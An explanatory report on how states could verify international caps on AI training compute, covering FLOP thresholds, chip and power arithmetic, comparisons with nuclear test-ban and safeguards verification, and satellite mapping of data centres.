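# Verifying international limits on AI training when the work happens in ordinary-looking buildings

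## What would inspectors have to check?

Verifying limits on AI training means checking that states keep an agreement to cap or pause the large computations that produce advanced AI models. No such agreement is in force, but researchers and campaigners have drafted several since 2023. They argue that more powerful models could help people build weapons of mass destruction, upset the balance between rival states or escape human control, and that no government will hold back for long if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, defines verification in general as one party's ability to attest to what another has done. AI training happens indoors, on machines that spend much of their time on ordinary commercial work.

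### Training, inference and the chips that do both

The models behind today's chatbots consist mainly of weights, which are hundreds of billions of numbers, or more, that determine how a model turns an input into an answer. A training run is the computation that produces or improves a model by adjusting those weights. The computer feeds the model a batch of text, compares its output with the text that should have followed, adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, and repeats this over trillions of words. Inference is running a finished model to answer requests.

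Training and inference both use AI chips, processors that carry out huge numbers of multiplications at the same time. Analysts usually count these chips in "H100-equivalents", comparing each with the H100 from the American company Nvidia. Operators wire thousands of chips into a cluster so that they can work on one model together. They house clusters in data centres, which supply the electricity and remove the heat. An operator can switch a cluster from inference to training by loading different software.

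Training a frontier model, one at the leading edge of ability, takes far more hardware than running it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) puts the number of chips needed for training at 10,000 or 100,000, while a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. (Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, a Californian organisation that argues for halting the development of superhuman AI.) Models are also easy to copy, since the weights of the top openly released ones take up about one terabyte, which fits on a single disk drive. A state could hardly prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to watch every small cluster able to run it, so the proposals concentrate on training, where a violation still needs a great deal of hardware.

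### Why the proposals limit computation

Training takes algorithms, data and computation, or "compute". The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Total FLOP measure the size of a training run, and FLOP per second measure the speed of a chip or cluster.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board argues for verifying computation because frontier models need it, it takes up space in large facilities, and engineers can measure it. Owners can also keep others from using a chip, which they can't do with an algorithm that anyone can copy. The supply of chips is also concentrated, with one company, TSMC of Taiwan, making about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) considered accounting for other resources instead. They found that electricity has too many other uses, and that data and algorithms have such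 a small physical footprint that accounting for them would be far more intrusive.

A limit on what models can do would address the actual worry more directly. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the agreement limits computation instead because a developer can estimate it before a run starts, whereas nobody knows a model's abilities until after training, when it may be too late to contain them.

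Training computation is only a proxy for how dangerous a model is, and it is becoming a less reliable one. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the European Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues, points out that developers now make models more capable by letting them reason for longer at inference and by training them on material that other models generated. It is also unclear how to count computation when a developer merges models. If ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) to train are merged, the result could be counted as a run of 10^26 FLOP or of only 10^25. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, for practicality, but concede that a developer could hide computation this way. Treaty drafters would have to settle such cases before inspectors could total a developer's computation.

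### Known sites and unknown sites

Inspectors would have to show that known data centres do only what the agreement permits and that no data centre of significant size is missing from the list. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes the corresponding violations as unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres. Later work breaks both tasks down further.

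In Baker and colleagues' scheme, owners of large amounts of computing power confidentially declare what they own and how they use it, and inspectors check whether the declarations are accurate and complete. "Large" means thousands of high-end chips working for several months, whether in one building or many. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) focus on tracking the chips themselves. They want every chip that could contribute to a violation to be in a monitored facility, and they consider three ways this could fail: a monitored facility breaks the rules, new chips never reach one, or existing chips stay hidden.

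| What inspectors must establish | Subgoal in Baker and colleagues | Sub-problem in Koopmanschap and Barten | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared work is what its owner says it is | 1.A | Prevent escape from the control regime | A firm reports a month of inference and spends it on training |
| Declared work keeps to the rules | 1.B | Prevent escape from the control regime | A firm openly reports a run that lacks the required approval and hopes that nobody notices |
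| Declared clusters do no unreported work | 2.A | Prevent escape from the control regime | A firm reports only half of what its chips did |
| No large stock of existing chips is missing from the declarations | 2.B | Detect hidden capacity | Chips run in an unreported building, or in a closed-off part of a reported one |
| New chips go only to monitored sites | 2.B | Prevent uncontrolled resource acquisition | A shipment disappears between the factory and its declared destination |

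The tools inspectors can use depend on whether they know about a building. At a known building, they can inspect power meters and network cables, interview staff, and rerun a sample of declared work, supplied by the owner, on trusted machines. They can do none of this at an unknown building until someone finds it. In practice, this distinction matters more than the one Baker and colleagues mainly use, between declared and undeclared work, which groups secret training in a reported building with a secret building.

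Tracking new chips and searching for old ones also depend on each other. Koopmanschap and Barten reason that if every chip that left a factory after the agreement began went to a monitored site, states would need to search for hidden stocks only once, at the start. If any new chips escaped tracking, states would have to keep searching indefinitely.

A state needs only one undetected route to cheat, so Baker and colleagues treat a regime's overall chance of catching a violation as roughly its chance at the weakest subgoal. Even perfect monitoring of every declared site would achieve little if a hidden site had a 90% chance of staying hidden. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, because a state could combine small violations across several subgoals. To allow for this, they suggest setting the threshold for a violation under each subgoal below the amount that matters overall, for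 example at half that amount.

### Where the proposals draw the line

A training threshold is the amount of computation above which an agreement bans a run or requires its developer to declare it. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international agreements or their verification and found that only four give a numerical threshold. The strictest is MIRI's draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The other three are in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025).

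| Proposal | Ban on training runs above | Monitoring or licence required above | Limits on clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | More than 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored sites |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^19 FLOP per second; licence above 10^17 |
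| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^20 FLOP per second; licence above 10^18 |

None of these limits is in force internationally. In the second row, Koopmanschap and Barten list 10^25 FLOP as a ban, but Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it only as an example of an initial ceiling that would bring closer scrutiny. Some domestic rules use similar numbers for a different purpose. Under the European Union's AI Act, a provider may train a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP but takes on extra duties, such as notifying the European Commission, assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. In the United States, the AI Diffusion Framework of early 2025 set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, as Kumar and Manning (2025) describe in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*.

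The industry has already passed the lower figures. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. A ban at 10^24 would rule out new runs a hundred times smaller than the largest ones. It would also rule out runs the size of those behind the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which MIRI estimates at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which it estimates at 5 × 10^24.

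MIRI set the figure so low because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would need, and it would rather stop too early than too late. Its draft leaves existing models in use and lets developers train them further, up to 10^23 FLOP. How low the limit is set determines what kind of building inspectors have to look for.

### From a limit to a building

Erben and colleagues give the conversion as a single multiplication:

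total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × running time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is usually between 20% and 60% when developers train language models, because chips wait for data to arrive from memory and for earlier steps to finish.

A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents can perform 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. Each chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, so at 40% utilisation it performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The cluster therefore performs 4 × 10^18 per second and reaches 10^25 FLOP after 2.5 million seconds. One H100 with its supporting equipment draws roughly 1 kW, so the site would draw about 10 MW. A site with 1,000 chips would draw about 1 MW and perform 10^24 FLOP in the same time.

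Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B, which used 16,384 H100s, provides a rough check on the method. Erben and colleagues put the run at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. They calculate this without reference to the hardware, by counting six operations per parameter (model weight) for each token (fragment of text) in the training data. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would need 67 days to do this much computation. Leading runs typically last two to four months, so the two methods roughly agree. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators, partly because developers guard the details of their models and data more closely than the number of chips they used.

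Running time is the least constrained factor in the compute calculation, and a violator controls it. The table holds utilisation at 40% and shows how many H100-equivalents it would take to reach each limit. Every thousand chips draw about one megawatt.

| Size of run | Chips needed to finish in 29 days | In 120 days | In one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 | 240 | 80 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 | 2,400 | 800 |
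| 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 | 24,000 | 8,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,000,000 | 240,000 | 80,000 |

A stricter limit brings many more buildings into scope, including smaller and more ordinary ones. A ban at 10^27 FLOP concerns sites that draw at least tens of megawatts, or around a gigawatt if the operator wants to train quickly, while a ban at 10^24 concerns sites that may draw less than a tenth of a megawatt. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. At the 0.1 MW end, 100 H100-equivalents fit inside a 12-metre container, and satellites become much less useful well before sites get that small.

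MIRI's drafters acknowledge this drawback. They write that 100,000 chips and a run of 10^26 FLOP are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips and a run of 10^24, and that they gave the point little weight. Their rule against keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites is meant to leave a violator too few chips to reach 10^24 FLOP in a reasonable time. They calculate that 16 H100s would need 730 days. That assumes about 10^15 useful operations per second from each chip, which an H100 can approach with the coarser 8-bit numbers that some developers now use. At the rate in the table, the run would take nearly five years. The drafters also concede that inspectors probably could not reliably find a group of 16 chips. The rule protects the limit only if nobody secretly assembles several such groups.

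### Why the limit would have to fall

Developers keep finding better training methods and data, so reaching a given ability takes fewer FLOP each year, a trend usually called algorithmic progress. An agreement meant to keep some dangerous ability out of reach has to lower its FLOP threshold at the same pace.

Estimates of that pace vary widely. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 study that found a threefold reduction each year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold, also from 2024 research. More recent estimates are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its sixtyfold figure by weighting levels of ability according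 to the author's judgement; the median of the same data is sixteenfold. Ho calls the evidence shoddy. Few developers publish how much computation they used, and tests of ability go out of date too quickly to provide a long series of measurements. Tenfold is a fair working figure if it is used with that wide range in mind.

Suppose an ability takes 10^25 FLOP to produce today, or 10,000 chips running for 29 days. After three years, about 370 chips could produce it in the same time if the computation required falls threefold a year, or ten chips if it falls tenfold a year. Newer chips also fit the same computation into less space.

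Small clusters may benefit less than these rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the run. In one comparison that Ho cites, a modern model design needed 6.3 times less computation than an older one at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. A violator confined to a small site would miss part of such gains. But the experiments stop at 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the lowest threshold for a ban in the proposals, so any estimates for larger runs are extrapolated.

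Better data, which Ho considers another large source of progress, is less reassuring. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the computation. Developers could still use this method under an agreement that leaves today's strongest models in use.

Barnett distinguishes two consequences for inspectors. Inside monitored sites, the parties must lower the threshold, which requires a decision but no new equipment. Outside those sites, previously adequate searches are no longer enough, because clusters that were once too small to matter have become relevant.

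The proposals differ on what to do as training comes to need less computation. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise the computation threshold regularly, lowering it when a new model matched earlier performance with less computation. That keeps the rule up to date but does not help inspectors find the smaller sites. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed amount of computation or level of ability can stay out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to gain time for governments to understand new abilities and prepare defences before they spread. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, and would also restrict research on better training methods. Without such restrictions, they argue, the size of cluster that inspectors must monitor would shrink threefold every year, until they had to monitor ordinary consumer computers.

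## Why can AI training not be detected the way nuclear tests are?

A nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, so states can largely monitor a test ban from outside one another's borders. A training run only warms a building and uses electricity, as would any other job on the same chips. To check a limit on training, states would need records, instruments or inspectors at the site. The Soviet Union's refusal to allow inspections determined what the first nuclear test ban covered.

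### How the test-ban network works

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. The CTBTO in Vienna, which is preparing to verify the treaty, is building a worldwide network, the International Monitoring System. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the finished network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The CTBTO had certified 293 of the stations by the end of 2025.

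| Type of station | Planned | Certified | What it picks up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | 155 | Waves travelling through rock |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | Sound in the air too low for people to hear |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | Sound waves in the oceans |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 | Radioactive particles and, at half of the planned stations, gases |

An underground explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in every direction. The push travels through the earth as a wave, and analysts use its arrival times at different seismic stations to work out where and when the explosion happened. They then have to rule out an earthquake. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces stronger sideways waves, relative to the first push, than an explosion does. Many earthquakes also start deeper than anyone can drill, which rules out an explosion.

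Seismic waves alone cannot show that an explosion was nuclear, because mines use explosives too. Radioactive particles or gases can, if any escape from the ground. To find where they came from, analysts run a model of the world's winds backwards in time, as Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. (Baker is also the first author of the 2025 scheme for checking declared and undeclared computation.)

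The network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, according to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026). That is roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. The network detected all six tests that North Korea declared between 2006 and 2017.

Below that limit, governments still argue about what happened. In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly testing a weapon on 22 June 2020 by "decoupling", which means exploding the device inside an underground cavity so that weaker waves reach the rock outside, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM). An American official put the event at magnitude 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. Floyd (2026) confirmed that the network had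 recorded two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart, but both were far below the size at which it can identify a nuclear test. China called the accusation "entirely unfounded", and PISM noted that no other government had confirmed it. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off a chemical explosive underground to improve its ability to detect decoupled tests, according to Singh (2026) in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*.

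An inspection might settle such a case. Under the treaty, 30 of the 51 members of the CTBTO's executive council could vote to send inspectors, who would look for radioactive material, cavities, rubble and aftershocks. But the treaty is not in force, because it needs ratification by 44 named states and nine of those ratifications were missing in November 2025, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*.

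### The 1963 dispute over inspections

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 and began to negotiate a permanent ban. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, the United States followed within weeks, and the talks dragged on. Seismologists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to visit the sites of suspicious events. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, often said that three visits a year would be enough and that any more would amount to spying, according to *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the State Department's summary of the American records.

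The United States and the Soviet Union came close on the number of inspections. The United States at first wanted about twenty a year. In December 1962 Khrushchev accepted what he took to be an American offer of two to four. Kennedy replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the American negotiator remembered offering eight to ten. By April 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three and the United States was asking for seven. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote in a joint letter that the difference "should not be impossible to resolve" (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, 1963).

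Khrushchev had also offered to host three unmanned seismic stations. Kennedy objected that all three sites lay outside the regions with the most earthquakes. Stations there would help detect more events, he wrote, but would do little to identify which were earthquakes. Khrushchev agreed to move two of them, but Washington still wanted inspections. Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative* that the figures of three and seven inspections were political judgements about how much uncertainty each government would accept, and did not come from seismology.

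In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections. The negotiators turned to a narrower ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which they signed on 5 August. The ban left out underground tests, the only kind for which the United States had insisted on inspections, and the American government began preparing more underground tests that same month.

AI training resembles the underground nuclear tests that negotiators left out of the 1963 test ban, because verifying limits on it would also require access to the other side's territory. The nearest equivalent to that compromise would be to limit only the very largest training runs, whose sites are hard to hide. Smaller runs would remain permitted, as underground tests did.

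### What an explosion has and a training run lacks

A training run can release as much energy as a nuclear test, but too slowly for seismic monitoring to detect. A run of 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW for 29 days. That adds up to 25 terajoules, the energy of a 6-kiloton explosion, which is twelve times the CTBTO's detection limit. A bomb releases its energy in about a millionth of a second and part of it becomes a shock wave, whereas a data centre releases the same energy over a month as warm air and water. The CTBTO's other sensors can't detect training either, because it produces no blast for microphones to pick up and no radioactive material.

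A nuclear test also gives analysts a time and a place to investigate. A training run may have no single moment when anything unusual happens. A developer can pause it, resume it later, or move it to another site, and a threshold applies to the run's total computation.

A weapons tester can muffle an explosion but not silence it. A data-centre operator can't avoid giving off heat either, because nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, which satellites can sometimes detect. But the amount of heat depends on how much electricity the chips use, whatever they are calculating, so it doesn't show whether they are training AI. An explosion also leaves a cavity and radioactive debris that inspectors can look for months later. After a training run, the chips go back to other work and look just as they did before. The remaining evidence is files and records, which the operator can delete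 or falsify.

The greatest difference is that data centres have many lawful uses. Engineers once proposed peaceful uses for nuclear explosions too, such as mining and digging canals, and the Western draft of the 1963 treaty allowed these if the parties agreed. The Americans gave up that clause in exchange for a right to withdraw, so any nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water became a violation. None of the AI proposals bans all computing, and most would let developers go on training below a threshold. An inspector who knew that a site was training a model would still have to find out how large the run was.

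Two American–Soviet treaties from the 1970s are a closer parallel to limits on AI training than a test ban is, because they capped the size of underground explosions instead of banning them. One, the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, lets inspectors bring instruments to the site when a planned explosion comes close enough to the limit. The parties wanted on-site measurements even though the explosions' seismic signals cross continents.

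*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues more broadly that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, while no comparable method can detect harmful outcomes from AI in advance. That is a fair description of attempts to predict what a model will do, but it applies less to computation, which engineers can measure if they have access to the machines.

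### Why dual-use technology resists arms control

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, yet states have managed to limit many weapons. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), political scientists Vaynman and Volpe try to explain why states have limited some weapons but not others. They consider how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones (distinguishability) and how widely armed forces and the economy use it (integration).

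Low distinguishability makes cheating easier to disguise, so the parties need closer inspections. High integration makes inspections more dangerous to the host, because an inspector checking one thing can learn about many others. When a technology is hard to distinguish and highly integrated, the parties need intrusive inspections but cannot safely allow them. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

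The history of long-range rockets shows how much it matters whether military and civilian technology can be told apart. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and asked to inspect both missile and space-launch sites, because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for both. The Soviets refused. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. American analysts could tell them apart from a distance, the United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

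By contrast, three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both armies and businesses had come to rely on satellites. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify, and that inspections could reveal too much about other American systems.

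Vaynman and Volpe applied their two tests to 24 military technologies. They divided some of these into periods, which made 29 cases. Five fell into the dead zone: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. Of these, only biotechnology led to an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system.

They also place AI in the dead zone and expect attempts to control it to fail. A training limit depends on whether an observer can tell permitted from banned computation, so the table applies their criteria to that question. It includes nuclear technology, which states do inspect, for comparison.

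| Criterion | Nuclear technology | AI chips and data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Physical appearance | The same kind of plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material | The same chips and buildings serve permitted and banned work |
| Path of development | Civil and weapons programmes overlap until the last stage | Permitted and banned runs differ mainly in size |
| Pattern of deployment | A weapons programme can pass for a civil one | Large inference services also need many thousands of chips |
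| Speed of conversion | Faster as a state accumulates material | As fast as an operator can load other software |
| Range of uses | Mainly electricity and strategic weapons | Many industries and military tasks |
| Cost | High | High for a large cluster, low for a few rented chips |

Military and civilian uses are about as hard to tell apart in AI as in nuclear technology, but AI is much more closely integrated with other civilian and military activities. When West German officials considered nuclear inspections in 1967, they worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear industrial secrets, but not that they would learn about the rest of the country's defences. Inspectors at a large data centre could learn about more than AI training, because it may hold the work of thousands of customers, perhaps including the armed forces, alongside the developer's own models and methods.

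The verdict on AI is less certain than it sounds. Vaynman and Volpe were considering bans on military uses of AI, where an inspector might have to examine a system's code to learn its purpose. A training threshold applies to civilian and military runs alike, so the inspector needs to know only how much computation took place and whether it was training. Their data also leave out components such as microprocessors. They expect most of the excluded technologies to be indistinguishable and highly integrated, and note that states have made no agreements to limit them, but add that states had little to gain from trying. The verdict also rests on only five cases, and one of them, the motor vehicle, seems a weak comparison for AI.

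States can also improve their chances by choosing what to limit. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, which was easier to observe than their production. START I, a later American–Soviet treaty, required different types of missile to have features that inspectors could recognise on site or in satellite images. An AI agreement could similarly require inference clusters to use network links too slow for large training runs. It could also cover only the largest runs, which few organisations can afford. A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would bring inspectors into many more businesses, and so deeper into the dead zone.

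### Which treaty is the closest precedent?

Several arms-control treaties cover activities that, like AI training, have a large lawful counterpart. The table includes the nuclear test ban for comparison.

| Agreement | Lawful counterpart | How it is checked | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive test ban | None | Remote sensors, with inspections only after entry into force | All six declared North Korean tests detected; disputes about smaller events |
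| Nuclear safeguards | Nuclear power | Declarations, measurements, seals, cameras and visits | No known attempt to divert a bomb's worth of material from a declared site; several secret sites missed |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical industry | Declarations and plant inspections, with limits to protect trade secrets | Inspections accepted across a large private industry |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Medicine and biotechnology | No verification system | A large secret Soviet programme, which Russia acknowledged in 1992 |

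Nuclear safeguards are the most developed model for verification. States without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors count, weigh and sample it. The agency uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb (8 kg for plutonium). It typically inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon. For the most sensitive material, it aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion. An AI inspectorate could use the same reasoning, with the training threshold in place of the significant quantity. Since a large cluster can pass the threshold within a month, inspections every three months would come too late unless tamper-proof instruments kept records in between.

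Uranium centrifuge plants resemble data centres. Operators can rearrange centrifuges that make reactor fuel to make bomb material, much as a data centre can switch from inference to training. Even in the nuclear field, a building full of quiet machines is hard to detect remotely. *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* (Göttsche and Glaser, 2021) describes a study of whether air, water and soil samples could reveal secret nuclear work across a wide area. The study found that centrifuge plants were the hardest to detect.

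Inspectors inside a nuclear plant can wipe a cloth over a surface and find particles that show what the operator has been making. Computation leaves no such residue. Inspectors can count chips much as they account for nuclear material, but the count doesn't show what the chips have done. To establish that, an AI agreement would need other kinds of evidence, such as records that inspectors can test.

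Chemical weapons inspections are a closer match for the commercial side of the problem. The chemical industry is large, mostly private and protective of its trade secrets, and its companies pressed for limits on what inspectors could see. Negotiators still agreed on an intrusive system. But chemical weapons had only a narrow role in armed forces, so inspections put few other military secrets at risk. This will be less true of AI as armed forces adopt it more widely.

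Vaynman and Volpe's theory does not explain why the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors and the Biological Weapons Convention has none. They rate both chemical weapons and modern biological weapons as hard to distinguish from civilian technology, little integrated in armed forces and highly integrated in the economy. Quantity may partly explain the difference. A militarily useful stock of chemical weapons takes tonnes of material and plants to make it, whereas a laboratory can grow a biological agent from a tiny sample. Training a frontier model is closer to making chemical weapons because it takes a great deal of equipment, but a finished model is closer to a biological agent because anyone can copy it onto a disk. As algorithmic progress reduces the equipment needed, training also becomes more like making biological weapons.

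Baker is more hopeful than Vaynman and Volpe. He concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying limits on large-scale training would be no worse than those states overcame in nuclear arms control. His case depends on hardware that would let inspectors check how a chip was used without seeing the customer's data or code. If it worked, inspections would reveal far less about the rest of the building, so high integration would matter less. In 2023 such methods still needed research, and Baker counts developing them among the essential preparations.

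His review of the nuclear record supports part of this optimism. In each of the three main fields (safeguards, American–Russian arms limits and test bans), the strongest widely used system has had no known major failure. But few states have put those systems to the test, and a successful violation might have gone undetected. The older form of safeguards, which focused on declared sites, missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

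Baker also recommends starting with a limited system that governments can expand later, because every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA began to apply its standard safeguards in the early 1970s and gained broader powers to look for secret sites only in the late 1990s, after the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme. An AI agreement could not wait 25 years for those broader powers, because long before then algorithmic progress would shrink the clusters that inspectors have to find.

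## What can satellites, heat sensors and power records find?

A large data centre is hard to hide from a satellite because it needs a lot of electricity and cooling, and much of the equipment for both stands outdoors. States can photograph one another's territory from orbit without permission, and arms-control treaties call such monitoring "national technical means". It works well for the largest AI sites but much less well for small ones, and it doesn't show what the chips are computing at a site of any size.

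### What a data centre looks like from above

The main hall of a data centre looks much like a warehouse, with a large footprint and a flat, pale roof. Analysts tell the two apart by what surrounds the building. A warehouse has lorries and loading bays along its sides, while a data centre has cooling units, backup generators and a substation. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the organisation maps AI data centres, lists these as the features that together distinguish the buildings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds gas turbines, which some sites use as their main power source. The table combines the two descriptions.

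| Feature | Purpose | Appearance from above | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling units | Carry heat away from the chips | Boxes with fans on top, on the roof or beside the hall | Water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors, and a standard Amazon design has no obvious outdoor fans |
| Backup generators | Supply power if the main source fails | Rows of pale, narrow boxes without fans | They resemble shipping containers |
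| Substation | Lowers the voltage of power from the grid | A grey lot with transformers, steel frames and cables | It may be indoors, as is common in China, or may serve a neighbour |
| Gas turbines | Generate power on site | Larger units with round exhaust stacks | Many sites have none and use distant power stations |

The detail an analyst can see in a satellite image depends on its resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at 10 metres, which show cleared land and new roofs. Identifying the equipment requires a resolution of about 50 centimetres, and counting the fans on a cooling unit requires 30 centimetres or better. A recent image that sharp can cost hundreds to several thousand dollars.

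Construction is the easiest stage to follow. Going from a plan to a working data centre typically takes 18 to 30 months, during which builders clear land, lay foundations, raise a steel frame and install cooling. Before the roof goes on, an image may show how the rows of computers will be arranged. Once the site is running, little changes outside except the number of parked cars. Clouds can block ordinary cameras at any stage. Radar satellites, which send out microwaves and record the echo, work through cloud and at night (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*).

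### Combining images with permits and company records

Epoch's analysts usually learn of a site from news reports, company announcements, social media or existing databases, then search satellite images of the area. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they found freshly cleared land there and compared its buildings with a known Amazon site in Indiana. They also find sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio, they discovered Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

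Public records fill in details that images leave out. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centres normally need an air-quality permit. The application lists the number and capacity of the generators, and often includes the owner's name and a site plan. Developers can make sites harder to trace by working through holding companies, as Meta did with Wildcat LLC. Even so, the market-research firm Cleanview says it found more than 500 planned American sites (*How we identified 500+ planned data centers*). Records can also mislead. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) used aerial images to check commercial listings, and warns that a listed address may belong to another building on the same campus and that the images may be out of date.

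To estimate a site's size, Epoch AI counts its cooling units. The cooling must carry away the heat from the computers, so it roughly matches their power:

computer power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from the number and width of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW from these, which almost exactly matched the water flow in a permit.

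Most estimates are rougher than that. Epoch expects its figure for a site's computer power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Larger errors occur when analysts misidentify the equipment. They once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too much for a building of that size. Independent sources help catch such mistakes. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch compared six estimates, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW.

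Converting power into computing capacity adds another source of error, because the result depends on which chips the site uses. Epoch AI often has to infer the type of chip from who owns the site and when it opened. *Google Omaha*, Epoch's entry for the whole Nebraska site, shows capacity growing from 199,000 H100-equivalents in September 2026 to a projected 904,000 in the third quarter of 2028, while power grows only from 237 to 395 MW. An analyst who counted cooling units and assumed the same chips throughout would estimate that computing capacity will grow by two thirds, when it is projected to more than quadruple.

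### How much of the world's AI computing is on the map?

At the end of November 2026 Epoch AI listed 99 AI data centres, whose computers can together draw 15.7 GW. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, draws 1,246 MW and has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100 chips. On 3 December Epoch estimated that its map covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% chance that the true share was between 30% and 79%.

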